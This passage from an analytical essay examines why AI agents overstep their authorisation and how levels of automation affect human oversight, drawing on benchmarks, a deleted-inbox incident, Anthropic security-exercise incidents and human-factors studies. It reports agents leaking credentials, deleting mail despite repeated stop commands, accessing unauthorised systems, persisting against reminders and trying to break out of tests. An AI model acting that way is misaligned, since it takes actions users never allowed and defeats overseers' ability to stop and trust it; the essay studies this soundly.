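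Step 3 depends on how developers train the system. In 2023 a critic argued that agents got their persistence from imitating human writing and from scaffolding that engineers had written by hand, which gave little reason to expect hidden objectives. The critic conceded that this argument would no longer hold if most of an agent's ability came to depend on reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily. Christiano thought reinforcement learning might well make a system want reward, or something that reliably went with reward in training, but he attributed this to general competence, not to the length of tasks. Developers could also have people rate each hour of a six-month project by how promising it looked. The system would then learn to do an hour's work that raters like, a much shorter-term aim than finishing the project, but it might finish fewer projects.

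### Measuring whether something is a tool

One critic tried to turn the dispute into a bet. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI could write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If so, he was 85% confident that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Someone on the other side objected that the whole disagreement was about "tool-like", which nobody could yet measure, just as people once couldn't say what separated living matter from dead. The critic suggested asking a panel of researchers to rate the system. He also asked how Soares could tell that existing models didn't want things if nobody knew what wanting would look like. That question is awkward for Soares because his argument starts from the observation that existing models don't want things.

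A third participant proposed a more workable definition of a tool-like system as one that has no unconditional preferences about the state of the world. A calculator, for example, turns inputs into outputs and has no preferences about anything else. One could test for this by changing the instructions partway through a job and seeing whether the behaviour changes with them, though the definition doesn't give a score.

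Suppose the billing agent erases the backups that the engineer wanted to keep. It may have *forgotten* an instruction because the harness summarised the earlier text and left out her request to wait. It may have *over-read* the task, taking "move the records and tidy up" to include erasing the backups. Or it may have had *a goal of its own* that conflicted with her wishes. Repeating the instruction should prevent forgetting, and stating the limits clearly should prevent over-reading, but neither would reliably stop a system with a goal of its own.

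### How often agents overstep

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding what their users had authorised, and developed them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. Each task specified the user's instruction, what counted as finishing, and which actions the user had not authorised. A run counted as overstepping if the agent took any of those actions, even a harmless one. In one task, a user asks for the cause of a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account, then reports the correct fix. Every task could be finished without overstepping, and the agents could ask a simulated user questions.

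Four models attempted every task, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, and overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, overstepped in 10.5% of its runs, and the worst, GLM 5.3 in the same harness, in 26.6%. Combinations that finished more tasks were no better at staying within bounds, and extra reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Every task contained some pressure to overstep, so the overall rate is not an estimate for everyday requests.

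Forgetting can't explain much of the 19.2%. One of the three harnesses never summarises its earlier text, and agents in it overstepped in 19.7% of runs, slightly more than in the other two. Ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting item just outside the task, led agents to overstep more often than planted malicious text did (23.5% against 17.6% in matched pairs of tasks). This looks like agents reading too much into their instructions, but the scoring records what they did, not why, so it can't exclude other motives.

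In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested this more directly by running the coding agent Claude Code on harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. On the same scenarios, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. The agent can't have forgotten a limit that nobody had given it, and one sentence probably wouldn't have stopped it from pursuing a goal that really conflicted with the user's. Qu and colleagues offer a less charitable explanation than "over-reading". They think that an agent given a written limit matches the wording and stops inferring limits from the task. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers this work, agents also took far fewer unrequested actions in a framework that asks before continuing than in more permissive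 ones.

*SNARE* (2026) recorded overstepping in 19.51% of harmless tasks, though the benchmark's scenarios were designed to elicit it. In one of those tasks, the agents were asked only to migrate an old database to a new layout, but all four pairings of agent and model leaked the company's live credentials.

Zhang and colleagues also found that agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, although this doesn't prove that asking caused the difference. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs in which the agent asked the user anything, it asked its first question only after its first unauthorised action.

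### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting emails anyway. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts, including a screenshot in which she tells the agent to stop three times between 6.01 and 6.03 while it keeps issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

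Yue's explanation was that the agent had forgotten her instruction. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that the harness summarised the earlier text, and her instruction was lost. Over-reading may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and wondered if she had missed one.

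The agent's own account was different. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is weak evidence of defiance, because her question had just put the instruction back in front of the model, and a language model can easily write a confession. It is harder to explain why the agent carried on after 6.01. The harness may not have passed her messages on until a batch of commands had finished, though that is a guess. The commands themselves stayed close to the job, clearing out old mail that wasn't on a list of messages to keep.

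### Anthropic's security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, when by mistake they did, and they weren't told which systems were in bounds. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, much closer in length to the billing job than to a quick errand.

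Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue and were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of the task. It found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned exercise. As the developer, Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and in July it had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, a view it later revised. METR is conducting an independent investigation. The experiments are therefore more informative than Anthropic's conclusion. Researchers replayed parts of the runs with one thing changed, which is close to the test that the definition of a tool suggested.

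One model had mistaken a real company for part of the exercise because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. In replays, the model interacted with the company's system about 69% of the time. This fell to about 23% when researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when they added an explicit prohibition from the operator. If the cause was over-reading, clearer limits should have this effect. Another model's assigned target had shut down. When researchers gave that model a way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The remaining incident is hard to attribute to a determination to win, because an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times in the original run, but the command for doing so didn't work.

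Claude Mythos 5 fits least well. When separate copies of the model were shown the results from its run one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly acknowledged this for about 1% of its actions. A reminder of the limits of the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the text, but in only 55% when one more turn followed and 40% when three did. The reminder was still in the text, so the model hadn't lost the instruction. It was also explicit, so over-reading is a poor explanation. The model's recent activity seems to have influenced it more than the reminder did.

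Soares has a point here, because a system that keeps returning to its task against an explicit instruction matches much of the prediction in steps 2 and 3. But people had still set the task, so this behavior doesn't support step 4. The model's own account of its motives is also not very reliable. When researchers described the question as private, it conceded in 27% of answers that it might be doing real harm, compared with 13% otherwise.

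Anthropic's findings about training also weaken the idea that models must become more reckless in pursuing tasks as they become more capable. While developing Mythos 5, the company left out some training tasks that were impossible to complete properly and that rewarded the model for accepting failure, which it now considers a mistake. A version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as more capable, never tried to break out of its test environment in a set of coding scenarios where Mythos 5 tried about 60% of the time. But in a harsher simulation designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5.1 still did something severely harmful in 33% of runs, against 82% for Mythos 5.

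The evidence favours over-reading as the explanation for most of these cases, and forgetting for the start of the inbox case. Neither explains Mythos 5's persistence with its assigned task. None of this behaviour requires the system to have a goal of its own, but a goal that usually coincided with finishing the job would be hard to detect. It would show mainly when that goal and the task called for different actions, and few of these tests created that situation.

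### Does overstepping increase with length?

Zhang and colleagues can't answer this, because they limited runs to five minutes and 35 turns, and they list long tasks as future work. They ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness, and only 24.3% of the pairings of combination and task produced an overstep in any of the three runs. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47%. Overstepping apparently clusters in particular situations, so the risk in a long job probably depends more on how many such situations it contains than on how many hours it takes.

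There are still reasons to expect longer jobs to go worse. They contain more decisions, and the harness is more likely to summarise the text, as it did with Yue's inbox. More also happens between an instruction and the moment it matters. If the engineer says at nine o'clock that nobody is to erase the backups without her, the agent may take hundreds of actions before it reaches them, and the effect of a reminder on Mythos 5 fell by more than half after only three turns. However, that experiment started from runs that had already gone wrong, with a model unusually prone to this. The length of Anthropic's four incidents also proves little unless we know how often equally long runs went well.

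To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare versions of a task that take five minutes, an hour and a day, with the same limits and temptations in each. For now, the engineer has good reason to suspect that the instruction she gave at nine o'clock will have less effect as the day goes on, but she doesn't know how much less.

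## Levels of automation and where a long-running assistant falls on them

If an instruction given at nine o'clock may have less influence by three, the engineer also needs a say later in the day, and the company has to decide how much. Designers of aircraft, power stations and undersea machinery faced this choice long before language models existed, and they drew up scales to describe the options.

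### From two answers to ten

At first, researchers mostly asked whether a task should be manual or automatic. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. A designer could use such a list to assign each task in a job to one or the other. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes this all-or-nothing division as the traditional one. It also explains that researchers became interested in arrangements in between because they hoped that people who kept some part in the work would understand better what was going on and cope better when they had to take over.

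The undersea machines of the 1970s were already hard to classify as simply manual or automatic. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Suppose an arm has to take a nut off a bolt. An operator on the ship can steer it through every turn, or she can guide it to the nut, let a computer repeat the grip and the turn until the nut comes loose, and take over if something slips. In the second case, the computer does nearly all the turning, but "automatic" describes the job poorly because the operator set it up and can take back control at any moment.

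Their report lists ten levels of automation, which people still use as a starting point. The table restates them in plain words, using the example of two customer records that may be duplicates.

| Level | Who does what | In the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides, and the computer at most carries out the decision | The engineer compares the records and tells the agent to merge them |
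| 2 | The computer works out the options | The agent lists three: merge, delete one, keep both |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one | It lists all three and recommends merging |
| 4 | The computer picks an action, which the person may or may not take | It recommends merging, and she does it or doesn't |
| 5 | The computer picks an action and takes it if the person approves | It asks whether it may merge them |
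| 6 | The computer picks an action and tells the person in time to stop it | It announces that it will merge them at 3.00 |
| 7 | The computer acts, and always tells the person afterwards | It merges them and sends her a message |
| 8 | The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked | It merges them, and she can look it up |
| 9 | The computer acts, and decides whether to tell the person | It merges them and reports only the cases it rates as doubtful |
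| 10 | The computer decides whether to act at all, and whether to tell anyone | It comes across the records during other work, merges them, and may never mention it |

At levels 3 and 4, the machine only suggests actions. At level 5 it acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action. From level 8 upwards, it can act without a person ever hearing about it. A tool that only produces output goes no higher than level 4, but if "tool" also includes systems that act with approval, the limit is level 5.

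The engineer may see almost the same message on her screen at levels 5 and 6, but if she has gone to lunch, an agent at level 5 waits for her and an agent at level 6 merges the records. In the original list, the person at level 6 had plenty of time to object. Sheridan later helped to reword the list, and in the newer version the person has only a restricted time.

### Stages, and the degree of automation

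That rewording appeared in an article by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which also addressed a gap in the ten levels. The levels describe who decides and who acts, but a machine can do a lot of work before there is anything to decide. The article therefore divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. In the billing job, the agent reads the records, works out that 212 customers are missing, decides to copy those customers across again, and then copies them. A designer can automate each stage to a different level.

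In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) recounts how this model led to the idea of a degree of automation, which combines stage and level. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree of automation if it operates at a higher level, a later stage, or both.

These rules leave some pairs of systems unranked. Suppose one program compares all the customer records by itself and gives the engineer a list of duplicates, with no advice on what to do about them. Another leaves her to find the duplicates, but suggests whether to merge or delete each pair. The first has a high level of automation at an early stage, and the second has a low level at a later stage. We can't tell which is more automated without knowing how many levels of analysis count as much as one level of choosing, and we can't work that out from the levels because they are only ranks.

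### Four settings for the billing job

The settings a company is most likely to consider do have a clear order. The numbers in this table refer to the ten levels.

| Setting | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Engineer supplies the records | AI | AI suggests, engineer decides (3 or 4) | Engineer |
| Prompt for each action | Agent, with approval | Agent | Agent proposes, engineer approves (5) | Agent |
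| One plan approval | Agent | Agent | Engineer approves the plan (5), then agent chooses each action (8) | Agent |
| Automated approval | Agent | Agent | Agent chooses and other software approves (8, or 9 if software selects what to report) | Agent |

Each row is at least as automated as the row above it at every stage, and more automated in at least one. Automated approval comes last even though a second program checks every action, because the levels are based only on what reaches a person, and two programs that check each other count as one machine.

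The analysis column is the same in every row. Even when the AI only gives advice, it judges whether two records belong to the same customer, and the engineer sees its conclusion. At level 5, she can approve or veto a merger, but she relies on an analysis she had no part in. She could redo the comparison herself, but that would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Several levels in one afternoon

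A sensible company would probably mix these settings. It might let the agent take the 395 reversible actions freely and keep a log (level 8), have it announce the customer e-mail 15 minutes before sending it (level 6), and require approval for the other four irreversible actions (level 5). Averaging ranks is dubious anyway, but the average here would be 7.97, compared with 8 if the agent never consulted anyone, so it barely reflects the controls on the five actions that could ruin the company.

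Airlines had similar trouble with autopilots. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 2013 report to the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and the resulting combinations don't fall into a single order from less to more automation. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

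Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning study human factors, or how people work with machines, largely in simulated nuclear control rooms. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they revisited a 1998 experiment in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had assigned levels of automation to six realistic scenarios. They tried to check those levels against the simulator's records. One formula counted the automatic equipment's actions and subtracted the number of times people stepped in, another used durations, and others left the people out. None reproduced the experts' levels, and they could justify almost any level for a scenario by choosing a formula.

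A supplier could also truthfully advertise either of two figures from the billing log. About 99% of all actions in the mixed setting were unsupervised, but the engineer could have stopped 100% of the irreversible ones.

### Ranking agents by what the user does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement, and distinguishes five roles for the user. It illustrates all five with the same agent and the same request, which is to help someone understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

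An *operator* plans and does the research herself, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. A *collaborator* edits the agent's plan, does some tasks herself, such as analysing the data, and can take over the agent's tasks at any time. A *consultant* can't take over, but the agent submits its plan to her, asks which topics deserve more depth, and redoes steps at her request. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action. The agent shows her its plan but doesn't invite comments. An *observer* can read a log and press an emergency stop.

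*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, includes both this scale and an older one by Morris and colleagues, which uses "consultant" and "collaborator" for the AI rather than the person. In the older scale, "consultant" ranks below "collaborator" because an AI consultant acts only when a person calls on it. Feng's consultant is a person whom the agent consults, and ranks above the collaborator. Feng's scale has begun to appear in company procedures. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts its five roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

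Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, so better models don't have to run with less supervision. Feng and colleagues' proposed test fits this distinction less well. An evaluator would run the agent alone, then add human involvement until it passed, and the least involvement it needed would determine its autonomy level. An agent that stops only when it gets stuck would therefore move to a higher level as it became more capable, even if no one redesigned it.

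In the billing job, the engineer is an operator if the agent only gives advice. If she approves one plan at nine o'clock, she is a consultant at that point, provided the agent revises the plan when she asks. After that she is little more than an observer. If approval is automated, she is an observer all day. The agent may also start other agents for parts of the work. Feng and colleagues count whoever makes the initial request as the user, and this can be an AI, so the first agent could be the approver for all the others. The scale would then show an approver even though no person was involved.

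### What happens between two decisions

The prompts for each action are harder to place. The user of an approver-level agent can say beforehand which actions need her approval. In the billing job, the engineer makes 400 decisions if she names every action, but only one, near the end of the day, if she names just the erasing of the backups. The remark about consulting before every action suggests that Feng and colleagues would put the 400 prompts at a lower level, but they don't say how many approvals would make the user something other than an approver. They also write that an approver-level agent that needs just one simple approval before it can go out and earn money has risks similar to those of an agent that needs none.

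Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, in which the computer picks an action and does it if the person agrees, is equally flexible because it depends on what counts as an action. "Merge these two records", "clean up the duplicates" and "move the billing records" all fit, since an agent could propose each one and an engineer could approve it.

None of these scales measures how much happens between one human decision and the next. In the billing job, that could be one action or all 400. An average can also mislead. Five prompts in the day works out to one for every 80 actions, but if the irreversible actions all fall in the last hour, she decides nothing for seven hours and then must make five important decisions in quick succession about work she hasn't followed.

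This omission matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose next year the company gives the agent a job of 4,000 actions and again approves one plan. Every stage is as automated as before and the engineer's role has the same name, but ten times as much happens without her. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, summarises a related complaint by the researcher Naikar that levels don't reflect how a system changes over time. The company could easily use the harness's log to count the actions the engineer didn't see. That count alone would be crude, since 300 file reads matter less than one decision about 212 missing customers, so the company could also count how many of those actions nobody could undo.

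### Do the scales help designers?

Naikar was one of several specialists who debated levels of automation in a 2018 issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, who had worked on such scales since the 1990s, wrote the opening article. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms he discussed: that designers shouldn't use some of the levels, that levels don't show who is responsible for the outcome, and that they address the wrong design question.

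To improve the scales, Kaber proposed describing each level in much more detail, including how it affects people's performance, workload and situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. He used the standard levels for self-driving cars as an example. He thought the driver should be more involved in navigating and in monitoring the road and the system at level 3, where the car drives itself under certain conditions.

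Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help, because they didn't think the existing levels predicted much in complex work. A much-cited analysis had pooled 18 studies and found that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Only four of the 18 had used anyone other than students, and in one of those four, military staff did tasks outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning compared the correlations between degree of automation and routine performance in those four studies, on a scale from −1 (more automation always goes with worse performance) to 1 (always with better). The results were −0.82, 0, 0 and 1, which gives the designer of a control room little to base a decision on.

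These numbers come from only four studies of quite different jobs, so they don't show that the scales fail in complex work either. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the prediction on expert operators in a full nuclear simulator and found no support for it. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues admitted that their pooled analysis had lacked real operators in realistic settings. But they objected that the simulator study had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant stuck while the software whose degree of automation varied kept working. They consider it an open question whether the prediction holds for complex work.

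Some practitioners don't find levels of automation useful. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, where a software architect from the oil-services company Schlumberger said that his technical group had spent five or six meetings on the idea. He asked whether anyone in the room was finding it useful, and nobody was.

Kaber replied that levels are handy and that designers should keep them until someone offers a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning thought that keeping them got in the way of finding a replacement, and warned that a misleading scale could contribute to unsafe designs. Forty years after his own list of levels, Sheridan expected the design of large systems to still depend mostly on "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". By 2019 Kaber was recommending levels alongside other methods. Designers would use the original levels early on to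 list the feasible ways of dividing the work between people and machines, then use his more detailed levels for specifics. After that they would rely on prototypes and on watching what people actually do.

Listing the possibilities is a good use of levels for the billing job too. An engineer who writes a level beside each of the agent's actions may notice that nobody has chosen one for the e-mail to customers. But she can't assume that she will catch a bad deletion just because deletions are at level 5. Kaber's detailed descriptions are meant to support that kind of inference, but for an agent that works all day they would require measurements of what people notice and miss at each level. The human-factors specialist Harold Price wrote in 1985 that designers lacked the performance data to make such predictions for new systems, and probably always would. More than thirty years later, Jamieson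 and Skraaning thought he had been right.

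## How people perform when automation hands the task back

Researchers have collected some of the data that Price found missing, much of it about what happens when a machine stops and a person has to take over. Someone who has been watching the machine usually performs worse then than someone who has been doing the work by hand. Human-factors researchers call this difference out-of-the-loop performance loss.

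Suppose the billing agent stops halfway through the switch-over and reports 40 accounts it can't match. An engineer who had moved the records herself would probably recognise some of them, but one who had spent the day approving the agent's requests would have only a list of account numbers to start from. The loss is the difference in how well the two engineers deal with those accounts. The agent may still have done the first half of the job faster and better than either engineer would have, so a company can gain from automation on most days and suffer the loss when the agent gets stuck.

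### Why watching is worse than doing

Part of the explanation is that watching is passive. Choosing an action forces a person to work out what is going on, and people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. People who only watch therefore have less situation awareness, and they lose more of it because they look less often at a machine that rarely fails.

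Automation also changes the feedback a person gets. An engineer who runs a conversion script by hand sees its warnings, but when the harness runs it, she may see only that the step has finished. People also lose skills they don't use.

Training slides hosted by NASA sort the resulting failures into not noticing that something is wrong, not understanding what is wrong, and no longer having the skill to deal with it. Their example of not noticing is a China Airlines jet that went into a barrel roll after its crew failed to monitor engine thrust.

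These causes need different remedies. A better display can restore the missing feedback but not a lost skill. Regular practice maintains the skill, but even a well-practised engineer won't know what happened to the 40 accounts if they weren't following the job.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument on this subject, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates most of the experiments. It concerns industrial plants where a machine controls the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers of such plants tend to regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including handling emergencies nobody foresaw.

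An emergency calls for an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to produce the opposite. When experienced operators change a plant's output by hand, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings back and forth. An experienced operator who has spent a few years only watching may have become a beginner again. If the output starts to swing after he takes over, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his corrections.

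Knowledge fades in a similar way. People learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, noted that former manual operators were running the automated plants of her time. She worried that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would never have had. Software engineering in 2026 may be at the same point, because many of the people who supervise agents learnt the work before agents could do it.

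Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled the process by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. In that time they formed predictions and half-made decisions, which are more useful in a crisis than a list of readings. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act without them.

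Asking the operator only to monitor the machine doesn't avoid the difficulty. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, so the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable. If the company doubted human judgement in this work, it is odd to rely on that judgement as the final check. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". The one solution she offered was to make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient.

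Operators could keep in practice by controlling the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or by using a simulator. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Operators get daily practice at a plant with frequent alarms but little at one that rarely needs them, so the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training.

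This argument relies on reasoning and examples, with few measurements. It explains why operators might do badly when they take over, but a designer choosing between two systems also needs to know how badly they would do and whether more automation makes it worse.

### Two experiments

In 1995 Mica Endsley and a colleague tested this with a navigation task. People made decisions with the help of an expert system, software that applies rules drawn from human expertise, until it failed. They then took longer to decide, and the slower decisions went with poorer situation awareness. People lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the decisions. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from active to passive information processing.

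Four years later, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people do a simulated control task that consisted of monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They varied which parts the computer did and made the automation fail several times.

While the computer worked, people gained most from having it implement decisions, but after it failed, they recovered worse than people who had implemented decisions themselves. Results were worse when a person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. When the computer selected the option, people reported less workload and had higher situation awareness, but performance hardly improved.

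That last result seems to contradict the 1995 experiment. Endsley has since suggested that when a computer takes over decisions, it frees attention that people may at first use to follow the situation. This benefit disappeared in experiments that gave people a second task. An engineer supervising an eight-hour job will almost certainly have other work to do, so she is unlikely to spend the freed attention on the agent.

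### Pooling 18 experiments

Single experiments like these are small and their results conflict, so in 2014 Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 of them in the analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning later criticised. It tested whether automation that improves results in normal running makes them worse after a failure. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

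The experiments measured very different things, such as the time taken to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, and few reported the size of their effects. The analysis used only rankings. In each experiment, it ranked the settings from least to most automated, ranked them again by results, and compared the two orders with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is

τ = (C − D) / N

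where N is the number of pairs of settings, C is the number of pairs in which the more automated setting scored higher, and D is the number in which it scored lower. Four settings make six pairs. If the more automated setting scores higher in five of them and lower in one, τ is 4/6, or about 0.67. A τ of 1 means that every step up in automation raised the score, and −1 that every step lowered it.

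Two settings counted as tied if the experiment found no statistically significant difference between them. With T tied pairs, the denominator becomes √(N(N − T)). For example, if the most automated of three settings did worse than the other two, which tied, τ would be −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.82.

The analysis then averaged τ across all the experiments that had measured a given outcome.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | Effect of more automation |
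|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 | Better |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −.337 | Worse |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −.242 | Lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | Lower |

If there were no ties, an average τ of .509 would mean that performance was better with the more automated of two settings about 75% of the time in normal running. An average of −.337 would mean that performance was worse with that setting about 67% of the time after a failure. Neither number measures how much better or worse, because τ treats a one-second delay and an hour-long delay alike.

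The benefit in normal running is the firmest of the four results, since only one of the 16 experiments showed the opposite. With more automation, performance after a failure got worse in five of nine experiments, and situation awareness fell in five of 11 and rose in two. The awareness figure includes some indirect evidence, because certain errors, such as following wrong advice, counted as signs of lost awareness.

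The workload result is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. The analysis gives a p-value of .056, meaning that a result this strong would occur about one time in 18 if automation had no effect. But its test statistic, −1.28 for 12 experiments, corresponds to about .11, or one time in nine. The analysis also codes the 1999 experiment as showing that workload rose steeply with automation, which is hard to reconcile with that experiment's report of lower workload when the computer selected options.

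### Where the harm seems to begin

In the pooled results, no medium degree of automation gave most of the benefit with few drawbacks, although some earlier researchers had hoped one would. Performance after a failure appeared to suffer most when a system went from only gathering or analysing information to also helping select or carry out actions. Six of the 18 experiments compared these two kinds of system, and their average τ was .68 for normal running and −.90 after a failure.

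The generation effect may explain this, since people who choose actions themselves have to keep thinking about the situation. Bainbridge had similarly argued that operators who follow a computer's instructions get no practice in thinking and react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves.

However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the figure of −.90 rests on just two values, −.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the pooled analysis. The 1999 experiment fits the boundary only partly, because it found that automating implementation harmed recovery, while automating selection was associated with higher awareness. The boundary is a plausible hypothesis with a good explanation, but it needs more experiments.

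If this is right, it is awkward for the idea of a tool. Karnofsky drew his line between displaying the best action and executing it, but in these experiments the line falls earlier, between telling a person what is the case and telling her what to do. A medical program that recommends a treatment belongs with a pump that gives the drug automatically, not with a program that offers only a diagnosis. So a tool that works out the best action and shows it to a person has already taken over the step that seemed to matter most, even if she carries out everything by hand.

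In the billing job, a program on the near side could show two customer records side by side, mark where they differ, and estimate an 85% chance that they belong to the same person. The engineer would still decide whether to merge them. A program that asks "Merge these records?" is on the far side, whether it is an adviser or an agent waiting for approval. The pooled analysis recommends that people keep at least some part in choosing and carrying out actions where it matters that they can take over. That is practical for five irreversible actions but would be very slow for 400.

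### The dispute over expert operators

Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who found no such trade-off in their nuclear simulator, used professionals.

In one study, software helped eight crews of three licensed operators through written procedures at four degrees of automation, from manual upwards. In each scenario, a crew first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief valves, and one valve stuck open. A disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown each made the stuck valve matter again, and the crew was supposed to isolate it by closing another valve. The degree of automation made no detectable difference to workload or to how well crews handled the fault, but situation awareness rose with more automation.

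Besides complaining that the software itself never failed, Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't have shown a trade-off between that and performance after a failure. They also thought eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. They criticized the awareness score because it came from asking operators, after each scenario, how important various readings from the plant had been, and an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. They added that the experiment's report had played down operators' statements that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

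In 2024, Endsley argued that a stuck valve was a fair test because many real failures start in the equipment that automation depends on. But she agreed with the other objections, and added that crews who had seen one stuck valve would expect another in the next scenario. She also thought the lack of competing tasks made the test too easy.

The simulator researchers replied that the later scenarios can't have been that predictable, because their crews had faced several problems at once and some never found the solution. They had also repeated the analysis with data from two more scenarios, enough to give a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, and still found no effect on performance. This is a good answer to the complaint about eight crews, but not to the one about awareness, because the awareness score still seems to reflect operators' general knowledge of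 the plant as much as their knowledge of its state at that moment.

Endsley also cites a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and classifies 58% of them as problems of lost awareness or being out of the loop. Professionals do lose track of what automation is doing, sometimes with terrible results. But the list leaves out flights on which pilots took over successfully, so it can't show whether more automation makes failure more likely.

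The billing engineer is an expert like the nuclear operators, but in most other ways she is more like the students. The operators worked in a crew, had written procedures, and monitored the plant continuously. She probably works alone, has no written procedure for 212 missing customers, and has a meeting at two, so it would be unwise to rely on the simulator result in her case.

### Skill loss outside the laboratory

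We can learn little about lost skill from these experiments, because people don't lose a skill in an afternoon. Professions that have recently started to use AI are a better place to look, and the most discussed example is colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

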